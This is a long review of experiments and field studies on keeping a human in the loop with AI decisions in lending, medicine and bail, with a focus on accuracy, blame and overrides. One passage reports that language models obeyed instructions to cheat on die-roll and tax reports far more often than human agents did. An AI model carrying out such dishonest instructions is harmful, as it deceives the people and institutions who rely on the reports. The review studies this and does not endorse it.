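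Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. The participants and a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student, such as family background, favourite subject and how many friends were not going to college.

For every block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive estimates from the model or from another person. Sele and Chugunova selected estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. For 108 participants, the estimate they received became their answer. The other 184 saw their estimate already filled in and could change it before submitting.

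Letting participants change the algorithm's estimate made them more likely to choose it over the human source. They chose it about 73% of the time, compared with 66% when they couldn't change it. They also reported more confidence in the answers they had been free to change. But those answers were less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4. The increase in error was small, about 3%, although human supervision is supposed to reduce error.

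Participants changed the AI's estimate 63% of the time, by an average of 6.9 percentiles, counting the times they left it alone. The lower accuracy therefore came from the views they formed after reading the profile, rather than from rubber-stamping.

They were also slightly less likely to change the worst estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, than the rest (60% against 64%), and they made smaller changes when they did. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake". But when the human and the model have the same information, a huge error usually means that a student did far better or worse than anyone could have predicted from the nine facts in the profile. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary second-guessing of a decent model adds noise. It is weaker evidence about faults that a reader could see, such as an extra zero in an applicant's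 income, because Sele and Chugunova didn't plant any.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, ran two experiments that separate the effects of information and skill. In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. A model trained on roughly 12,000 listings estimated the same prices from each house's street, city, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Fifty-three participants saw only these facts, and the other 48 also saw a photograph, which the model did not receive. Each person made an estimate, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer.

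In the second experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted photographs that the AI also saw. Some worked with an ordinary AI, and the rest with one that had also learned from human answers so that it would be good at the images people find hard.

| Average error (lower is better) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses, same facts | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 |
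| Houses, person also has a photo | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 |
| Images, ordinary AI | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% |
| Images, AI strong where people are weak | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% |

Hemmer and colleagues found that participants who had the same facts about the houses as the model improved its estimates by about $3,000, a difference that was not statistically significant. We would expect this from the equivalence result, although the participants were far from ideal reasoners and did much worse than the model on their own.

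A human can add accuracy even when the AI has the same information. On the images, people improved on the ordinary AI although both saw only the same picture. They did so because they have spent their lives recognising dogs and aeroplanes and make different mistakes from a neural network. With the second AI, whose mistakes overlapped even less with theirs, the error nearly halved.

For the comparison in the last row, Hemmer and colleagues picked the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them. On the full set of test images, the second AI was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%. An organisation that plans to let the AI decide alone should therefore buy the ordinary one, but an organisation that plans to keep a person in charge might do better with the less accurate one. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* similarly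 found that people improved more with the model that offered more information they weren't already using.

### How different the mistakes have to be

A standard result about averaging two estimates shows how much the officer's errors must differ from the model's for her estimate to improve accuracy. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the officer's have a standard deviation of 1.5, so she is clearly the worse judge. Giving her estimate some weight can reduce the error only if the correlation between her errors and the model's is below 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If she averages the two estimates equally, as many people would, the correlation has to be below 0.25.

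If the model has already drawn everything it can from the file, the officer's error is the model's error plus some unrelated noise of her own. The correlation between their errors is then exactly 0.67, and the best weight for her estimate is zero. A lower correlation would show that she gets something from the same file that the model misses. A lender with good records of both sets of estimates and the outcomes could check this without running an experiment, as long as the officers made their estimates before seeing the model's.

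*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions of this kind and finds that they can be surprisingly strict. Across a range of real forecasting benchmarks, current models didn't meet them without special prompting, and prompting the models to make different mistakes from people's did little to help. The conditions may be harder to meet in forecasting than in recognising dogs, because people haven't had a lifetime of accurate feedback on their forecasts. Lending looks more like forecasting than like recognising dogs.

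### When the person knows something more

In the house experiment, participants beat the model by about $15,000, or 9%, because they had the photograph. That gain depends on the model not having the photo, and a valuer could now give the photo to a system that reads images.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history contained the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. Radiologists normally see all this, but privacy rules and logistics make it hard to collect for training an AI. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays.

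Agarwal and colleagues could not establish the truth for most of these diseases, so they measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, but the AI's estimates did not on average, even though the radiologists moved their own estimates towards them. The AI's estimates improved readings when the AI was very confident and worsened them when it was unsure, and these effects offset each other.

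A fully rational radiologist could not do worse on average with the extra information, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for mistakes that fitted the data. They found that radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own reading, and treated the two as independent although both came partly from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the correlation neglect described in the earlier models.

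The same people could use the AI both too little and too much. Suppose a radiologist estimates from their own reading that the odds of a disease are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that the AI's output alone would multiply the odds by 6.

- If the AI is mostly reacting to the shadow she has already noticed, its output might justify multiplying her odds by only 1.5, which gives 27%.
- If it has found something she missed, the full 6 may be right, which gives 60%.
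- A radiologist who treats the AI as independent but discounts it might multiply by about 2.4 in both cases, which gives 38%.

She is then too worried about the first patient and not worried enough about the second. Telling her to trust the AI more would help with one patient and harm the other.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should read which X-rays, given the cost of radiologists' time. They found it best to send most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's advice. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's advice with their own judgment, many more cases would go to radiologists with that advice.

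This result is evidence against the usual defence of advisory AI. The radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but it helped them more when they worked without the AI's recommendation. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol wrote an editorial calling for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists. Under such a separation, the AI would still make some decisions without a doctor's approval.

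### Doctors and language models

Written medical cases come close to the equal-information condition, because a language model can read everything the doctor reads. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) was the first widely discussed trial with an AI-alone arm. In it, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases, and half of them could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

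The arms differed in how GPT-4 was prompted as well as in who decided. The researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the physicians typed whatever they thought worth asking. Some of the gap therefore reflects how the physicians consulted the model.

The same group then tested treatment and management decisions with 92 physicians in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025). This time, physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those with conventional references, and GPT-4 alone scored within a point of the assisted physicians. The trial detected no effect of physician involvement on GPT-4's performance, but its margin of error was wide.

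*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff et al., 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model tuned for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases with 20 clinicians. The clinicians' list of ten possible diagnoses contained the right one in about 36% of cases unaided and 52% with the model's help. The model's own list contained it in 59%.

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. When GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were given the full scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. The participants had the complete scenario, but the model had only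 what they chose to type, so the two did not have the same information during the conversation.

All these models are several generations old by late 2026, so their scores are out of date. The pattern may have lasted longer, because in the generative AI studies in the October 2026 meta-analysis, humans with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone.

Advice can improve more than accuracy. Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, tested a specialised AI, not a language model, that looks for a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Five cardiologists reported on 200 heart ultrasounds with and without it. The AI alone caught all 100 severe cases. Its advice didn't raise the cardiologists' rate of correct diagnosis, but they agreed with each other more, finished their reports faster and made better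 use of referrals for further tests. The study had only five readers, and the authors' affiliations include a company called Echo IQ. Still, a lender might value consistency between officers for its own sake, as applicants with identical files probably would, though a model deciding alone would be more consistent still.

### When the adviser starts to fail

In most of these experiments, the AI was accurate and the main risk was that people would make its results worse. The case for requiring a human signature depends more on what happens when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced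 readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly.

The fake AI was right on 70% of the later 40 mammograms. If the rates above apply to those 40, inexperienced readers were right roughly 62% of the time and very experienced readers roughly 71%. By this estimate, even the very experienced readers were only about as accurate as the AI.

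In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The participants' level of experience made no difference to the results.

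As the AI's accuracy fell, the physicians' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians judging unaided, whose accuracy held roughly steady. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said it had.

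Both results affect the value of a physician's signature. Her involvement reduced correct answers by about 9 per 100 when the AI was nearly always right, and increased them by about 58 per 100 when it was always wrong. If a hospital's AI were always in one of these two states, and all errors were equally serious, her involvement would do more good than harm only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time. Any hospital that checked its results would surely notice a failure on that scale. Schlicker and colleagues make the related point that hospitals and developers can watch for malfunctions across many patients in a way that a busy physician can't.

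### Forming a view first

A popular remedy is to make people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, in the hope that they will treat its recommendation as a second opinion instead of a starting point. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments that tested this on simulated criminal justice decisions. Wrong recommendations reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw them before judging than when they saw them afterwards. Many public systems show an official the computer's assessment with one button to confirm it and another to change it, so she never has to state her own view.

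The remedy failed in the heart-sound trial. Half of the physicians classified each recording before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. They did no better overall than those who saw the recommendation first. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65%, and they often abandoned a correct first answer.

The 12.5-point gap in the last block is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied so widely that the gap has a standard error of about 7 points. The trial gives good reason not to rely on judging first as protection, though little reason to think it does harm. Schlicker and colleagues noticed that physicians' confidence in their first, unaided judgement began to drop before their trust in the AI did. They tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy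 led physicians to take each disagreement as a sign that their own skills were declining. An officer whose lender constantly praises its model may reason the same way.

Hemmer and colleagues' participants also gave their own answer first in both experiments, and they gained from the AI's advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether the order helped. Answering first does leave a record of the person's own judgement. A lender that stores a loan officer's estimate from before she sees the AI's score can find out how often she changes a right answer to a wrong one, which can't be learned from her signature on the final letter.

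### Rare disasters, long use and real accountability

None of these experiments could detect a benefit that appears once in ten thousand decisions. A trial needs about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of including one such case, and the heart-sound trial had 1,920. Researchers therefore plant errors more often than any working system would make them. This probably overstates how well humans catch errors, since people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare.

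A loan officer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth keeping if she prevents rare, costly mistakes. Suppose her second-guessing costs the lender an average of 0.50 per loan, which a large experiment would detect. If, once in every 10,000 loans, she also stops a mistake that would have cost more than 5,000, the lender gains by keeping her. But a lender that relied on an experiment measuring average accuracy would have reason to remove her.

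Another gap is that Hemmer and colleagues' sessions lasted 20 to 30 minutes, while an officer may work with the same model for years. She might learn where it goes wrong, which participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not do because they never found out the right answers. Agarwal and colleagues mention learning and training as ways to achieve the gains that their radiologists missed. The officer might also lose the skill she needs to check the model. In a study of colonoscopy at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that the share of doctors' unassisted examinations that detected a precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22% after the doctors began using AI. The study compared periods before and after the AI arrived without randomising anyone, so something else may have changed as well.

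The participants also had little to lose. Hemmer and colleagues paid an extra pound to the best tenth of their participants, and participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could win at most 15 Swiss francs for accuracy. None of them had to answer to a patient or an applicant for a mistake. In Holstein and colleagues' model, higher stakes lead a person to do her own work where she would otherwise accept the AI's answer, so a doctor who could lose her licence might work more carefully than these results suggest. She might equally agree with the AI because that would be easier to defend if something went wrong.

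## Experiments on blame, honesty and acceptance

Whoever has the right to decide can be blamed if the decision turns out badly, and that risk may influence her choice regardless of what she knows about the case. Economists measured this effect between humans before anyone studied it with AI.

### Passing the decision to someone else

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. One player could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to the other two. He could also hand the choice to the second player, who had the same two options and the same payoffs. One of the other two players could then pay a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group. The second player knew nothing about the options that the first didn't, so handing over the choice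 could not make it better informed.

A first player who chose the unfair split himself lost 4.27 points on average. If he handed over the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, he lost only 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. Handing over the choice was his most profitable option, and 56% of first players did it when the others could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Each version had only about 35 first players, but the pattern was the same when the game was repeated over ten rounds. The losers never learned to blame the first player more, and first players handed over the choice increasingly often.

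In another version, the first player could hand the choice only to a computerised die, which had a known 40% chance of picking the unfair split. If it did, he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split himself. The losers took about a quarter fewer points in total from both players when the die made the unfair choice, whereas the total hardly changed when a person made it.

A scoring model differs from both a colleague and a die. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found in a laboratory experiment that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person, although the die result would have suggested the reverse.

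Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments they observed by how much a player's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, which is their measure of the player's responsibility. This measure predicted punishment better than theories based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions. If everyone knows that the loan officer signs whatever the model recommends, a wrongful refusal is already certain when the file reaches her desk. Her signature doesn't raise its probability, so on this measure she bears no responsibility. But observers who believe she reads each file would hold her responsible for the same refusal.

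### Advice as cover

Someone who follows advice still makes the decision, so advice should protect them from blame less than delegation would. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested this with real money. Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a carbon-offsetting charity got 40. Some first read a text, written by a person or by GPT-4, that urged one of the two options. They already knew the payoffs, so the text served only to persuade them. A representative sample of 633 Americans then decided how much of their own money to spend on punishing each choice.

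On average, they spent 5.41 points on a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice, 4.34 on one who had been advised to be selfish, and 6.12 on one who had rejected advice to be generous. It made no difference whether a person or GPT-4 had written the advice.

| What the decision-maker did | Punishment, compared with making the same choice alone |
|---|---|
| Rejected good advice (Leib and colleagues) | 113% |
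| Followed bad advice (Leib and colleagues) | 80% |
| Let a die decide, and it chose badly (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 64% |
| Let another person decide, who chose badly (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 31% |

The percentages come from different games, so they show a rough order at best. Still, the gap between advice and delegation is wide enough to suggest that the person who signs off on a decision keeps most of the blame.

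It also gives her a reason to agree with the model. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, people who did wrong against advice paid about 40% more than people who did the same thing on advice. An officer who expects similar treatment will want a stronger reason to reject the model's advice than to follow it, even if she reads the file just as well.

Judges seem to be more lenient when an algorithm's recommendation can shield them from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction behind it, and argues that a judge who releases someone who is then rearrested for violence suffers less if an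 algorithm recommended release. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Unlike most of the evidence on blame, they come from professionals whose mistakes were public.

### What the person in the loop feels

If signing leaves a person open to blame, she may also feel responsible and take more care. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. In each situation, participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. An AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six actions and others from only four, two or one. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure.

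People who had only one action to choose felt much less responsible for the crash. Judging by the published test statistic, the number of options accounts for about a third of the variation in how responsible people felt. Almost all of that comes from the one-option group, because people with two options felt as responsible as people with six. The one-option group did not hold the drone's developer more responsible, as participants rated the developer about the same in every group. Limiting people to one option was also the only restriction that made their choices more accurate.

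A loan officer who can only sign or refuse is in much the same position as that group. But refusing a loan settles the case, whereas rejecting every action did nothing to save the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2% of decisions. The officer may therefore feel more responsible than the participants did. The simulated AI also had information about which actions were unsafe, so it was better informed than the people overseeing it.

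Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants, with no sign of which member had caused it. They held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. The difference was 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. It appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human, which is surprising because people usually try to shift blame. Nyilasy and colleagues think the effect occurs because people see an AI as having little freedom to act otherwise.

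The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, and had no group in which a person decided alone. An officer might feel more responsible working with an AI than with a colleague, but less responsible than working alone. They also didn't register their hypotheses in advance, and their participants faced no real consequences for accepting blame in an imaginary bank.

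The experiment by Leib and colleagues measured both how evaluators assigned responsibility and how much they paid to punish. When decision-makers followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned about 38% of the responsibility to a human adviser and 36% to an AI. They therefore held a person who followed an AI slightly more responsible, but they didn't pay any more to punish that person. The difference of 7 to 14 points in the bank scenarios might shrink in the same way if people had to act on their judgments.

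### Who gets the blame

So a person gets less blame if she delegates to an AI than if she delegates to a human, about the same if an AI advises her instead of a human, and more if her teammate is an AI. Part of the explanation may be that people put more blame on whoever acts last. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes scenarios in which one party, human or AI, tells the other to make money, and the other decides on its own to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants assigned more blame to whichever party did the hacking. An officer who signs a wrongful refusal acts last in this sense, but if the model sends the letter without her, the model does.

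Blame can shift to the AI without anyone bearing it. The same paper cites earlier work in which people blamed a system less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. Together with the die result, this suggests that an automatic refusal may attract less blame in total than one signed by a person, and perhaps put less pressure on the lender to correct it. Most of these studies measure the blame given to the person and the AI but not to the company that deployed the system, which is the party regulators would pursue in lending. Faas and colleagues did ask about the developer, and participants held it as responsible as the AI.

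### Delegation and dishonesty

People also behave well because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether machines make it easier for people to avoid seeing themselves that way. Participants earned a cent for every point they reported on ten die rolls, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing one of three datasets to train it on, or setting a seven-notch dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

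About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose training data and 15% of those who set the dial. The figures were nearly the same in a study of 597 people who had no choice about delegating and in another of 801 people who could choose, about half of whom chose the machine. People cheated more when the instructions were vaguer, presumably because someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to tell the machine to report a two as a six.

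Only one of the seven notches counted as honest, so people turning the dial at random would have landed on it about 14% of the time, close to the 15% observed. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how high the reported rolls were, so the scoring can't explain the whole result.

A manager who tells a lending model to maximise profit is in the same position as the person at the dial and never has to look at an applicant whom the model misleads, whereas an officer who signs each letter does. The experiment had no group in which a person approved each report the program proposed, so we can only guess whether approval would bring honesty back towards 95%. The discount for following bad advice suggests that approval wouldn't restore it fully.

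In later experiments in the same series, people wrote instructions in plain language, and human agents or language models carried them out. When asked to cheat fully, the models did so about 95% of the time with die rolls and 60% of the time in a similar task about declaring income for tax. Human agents complied only 25% to 40% of the time, although they earned more by obeying. They had the same instructions as the models but were more willing to refuse. This is the strongest experimental support here for keeping a human in the process when information is equal, though the human agents had to tell the lie themselves, which probably feels worse than approving one.

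The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban to the end of each request stopped them most effectively, but doing so would be inconvenient for a lending department. Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made them behave better in a game where a group must together contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

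### What applicants make of a signature

People affected by a decision may prefer one signed by a human even if it is no better. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems eight times each. The researchers randomly varied who decided, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and what safeguards it had. Because the error rate was stated and varied separately, the experiment can show how much applicants value a human decider at a given level of accuracy.

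| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews a rejection on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
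| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

Having a human decide affected applicants' choices as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. The human's advantage was about 29 points at error rates of 10% and 20%, and 24 points at 30%. It should have grown with the error rate if applicants wanted the human in order to catch mistakes.

The table also hints at how much applicants care what the human does. When the AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, yet this arrangement received about 90% as much credit as one in which a human decides every case. Respondents may have pictured themselves among those who passed, or they may have reacted mainly to the words "human decides".

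Results for loans are weaker. Wang and colleagues cite a lending scenario in which adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the decision was, and suggest that having a human supervise matters less than having a human decide. They also cite a study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Perceived fairness can depend on the task too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2018 experiment in which people judged human and algorithmic decisions about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair for hiring.

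The same review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), reports that 57% of people in one survey found automated résumé screening unacceptable. Acceptance of automated lending probably falls between that of scheduling and hiring.

These results all concern what people say they would prefer. The job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues couldn't reject both systems, and they didn't experience the delays that safeguards would add to a real application. Nobody told them how the human behaved, either. An applicant who reads "AI suggests, human decides" probably imagines a person weighing the case, and might feel differently on learning that this person had approved every AI recommendation that year.

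None of these experiments gave people that information and then asked them again. The nearest evidence comes from older research on fairness, which Wang and colleagues review. Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that people thought a decision fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to change anything. A procedure can therefore make a decision seem fairer without affecting the outcome. But those people had spoken for themselves, while a loan applicant doesn't see the officer sign and knows only what the lender says the review involved. A lender could test this cheaply by telling one group of applicants how often its officers change the model's decision.

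## Records of deployed systems: how often people override and what happens when they do

A lender's override rate is how often its officers change the model's decisions. If the lender published this rate, applicants couldn't tell from it alone how good the officers' judgement was. A low rate can mean that officers assessed the model's decisions well or didn't assess them at all. Officers who override often may know a great deal that the model doesn't, or they may distrust it.

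The outcomes of the overridden cases can separate these explanations. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 applicants, officers at two lenders each approve 30 people whom the model would have refused. At the first lender 27 of them repay, and at the second 15 do. With the earlier values of 10 for a good loan and −30 for a bad one, the first lender gains 180 from its overrides and the second loses 300, although both have the same override rate.

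Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge. When an officer refuses someone whom the model would have approved, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because the human's decision determines which outcomes get recorded. Researchers who study deployed systems have to work around this problem and also ask where any gain came from. If an officer beats the model by knowing more about the applicant, that doesn't show how an officer with only the same information as the model would do.

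### One county's judge, with and without a risk score

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information, such as the county's tolerance for risk, and recommends a signature or cash. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which the judge saw this recommendation in a random half of cases. They used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

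| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Most organisations have only the kind of data in the right-hand column, where the judge overrode the tool in about 25% of cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time even when the judge couldn't see it, and showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The override rate therefore doesn't mean that the judge deferred to the tool in the other 75% of cases. An organisation can't tell how much its staff defer to a system unless it also knows how often they would have agreed with it anyway.

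The recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as a mistake if the judge required cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature, or released someone on a signature who then got into trouble.

The tool decided no cases alone in the trial, so the researchers had to work out how it would have done. Where the judge and the tool agreed, the result would have been the same. Where the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended cash, the records show what that person did next. The outcome is unknown only where the judge required cash and the tool would have released the person. These cases were less than a tenth of the total, so the researchers could calculate the best and worst results the tool might have achieved.

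Even with that allowance, the tool alone would have required cash unnecessarily much more often than the judge did. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also too harsh. For violent crime, the judge was the better choice if an unnecessary demand for cash counted at least about a third as much as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive.

The judge could learn things at the hearing that the tool did not use, but the trial doesn't show that this explains the judge's advantage. The tool recommended cash in about 36% of cases, and the judge required it in about 25%. Only about 5% of the people in the data went on to commit a violent crime, so requiring cash less often would have reduced mistakes by this measure, even with no extra information. The county could get some of this benefit by raising the tool's cut-off.

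### Ninety per cent of judges against the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with an algorithm that would release the same share of defendants, so that differences in leniency would not affect the result. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge does better than the algorithm only if fewer of the people she released missed court or were arrested again.

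Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used the outcomes of those judges' cases to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved.

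Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom it recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

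That last result follows from two figures. About 15.9% of the defendants whom the judges released missed court or were arrested again, while an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if the judges had released everyone. The people in jail must therefore have been less risky on average than the people released. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply that about 9% of those in jail would have missed court or been arrested again if released. That 9% is very rough because the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about two points either way, but the ranking of judges against the algorithm held up under several other methods of estimation.

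The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They also left smaller gaps between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Their results were not just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well. Yet they overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, and for similar defendants, so a court couldn't have used override rates to find its best or worst judges. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't distinguish the better judges either. The only background that mattered was police work, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

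This study also gives the best evidence on the source of any gain from overrides. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted under five minutes. Angelova and colleagues had the reports, so they knew nearly everything the judges had seen. Besides the algorithm's inputs, a report listed details of the charge, the defendant's address, race and gender, and sometimes a court officer's notes about mental illness or threats to a victim.

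To separate the effect of the algorithm's inputs from that of the additional details available to judges, they trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only those inputs. If the judges had used nothing else, they would have done about as well as their imitation. The better judges outperformed theirs, which suggests that the additional details helped them. The other judges did worse than theirs, so the same kind of details made their decisions worse.

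In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so this study offers little evidence that good judges make better use of the same information. The extra information that good judges had was all in a written report, which a newer system could also read. Nobody has tested whether the top 10% of judges would still outperform a system that read the report.

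Judges can also follow recommendations more often without becoming more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), also on bail decisions, found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The pattern disappeared soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges overrode less because the public was watching, which fits the experiments on using advice to avoid blame.

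These two courts may not be typical, but the wider record isn't much more encouraging. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Wisconsin and mid-Atlantic results conflict less than they seem to, because the Wisconsin judge did better than a tool whose cut-off was too harsh, while most mid-Atlantic judges did worse than an algorithm that had to release exactly as many people as they did. If an organisation's staff do better than a model, it should check whether they are better at ranking cases or just prefer a different cut-off, because it can change a cut-off without keeping a person in every decision.

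### Managers who hire against the test

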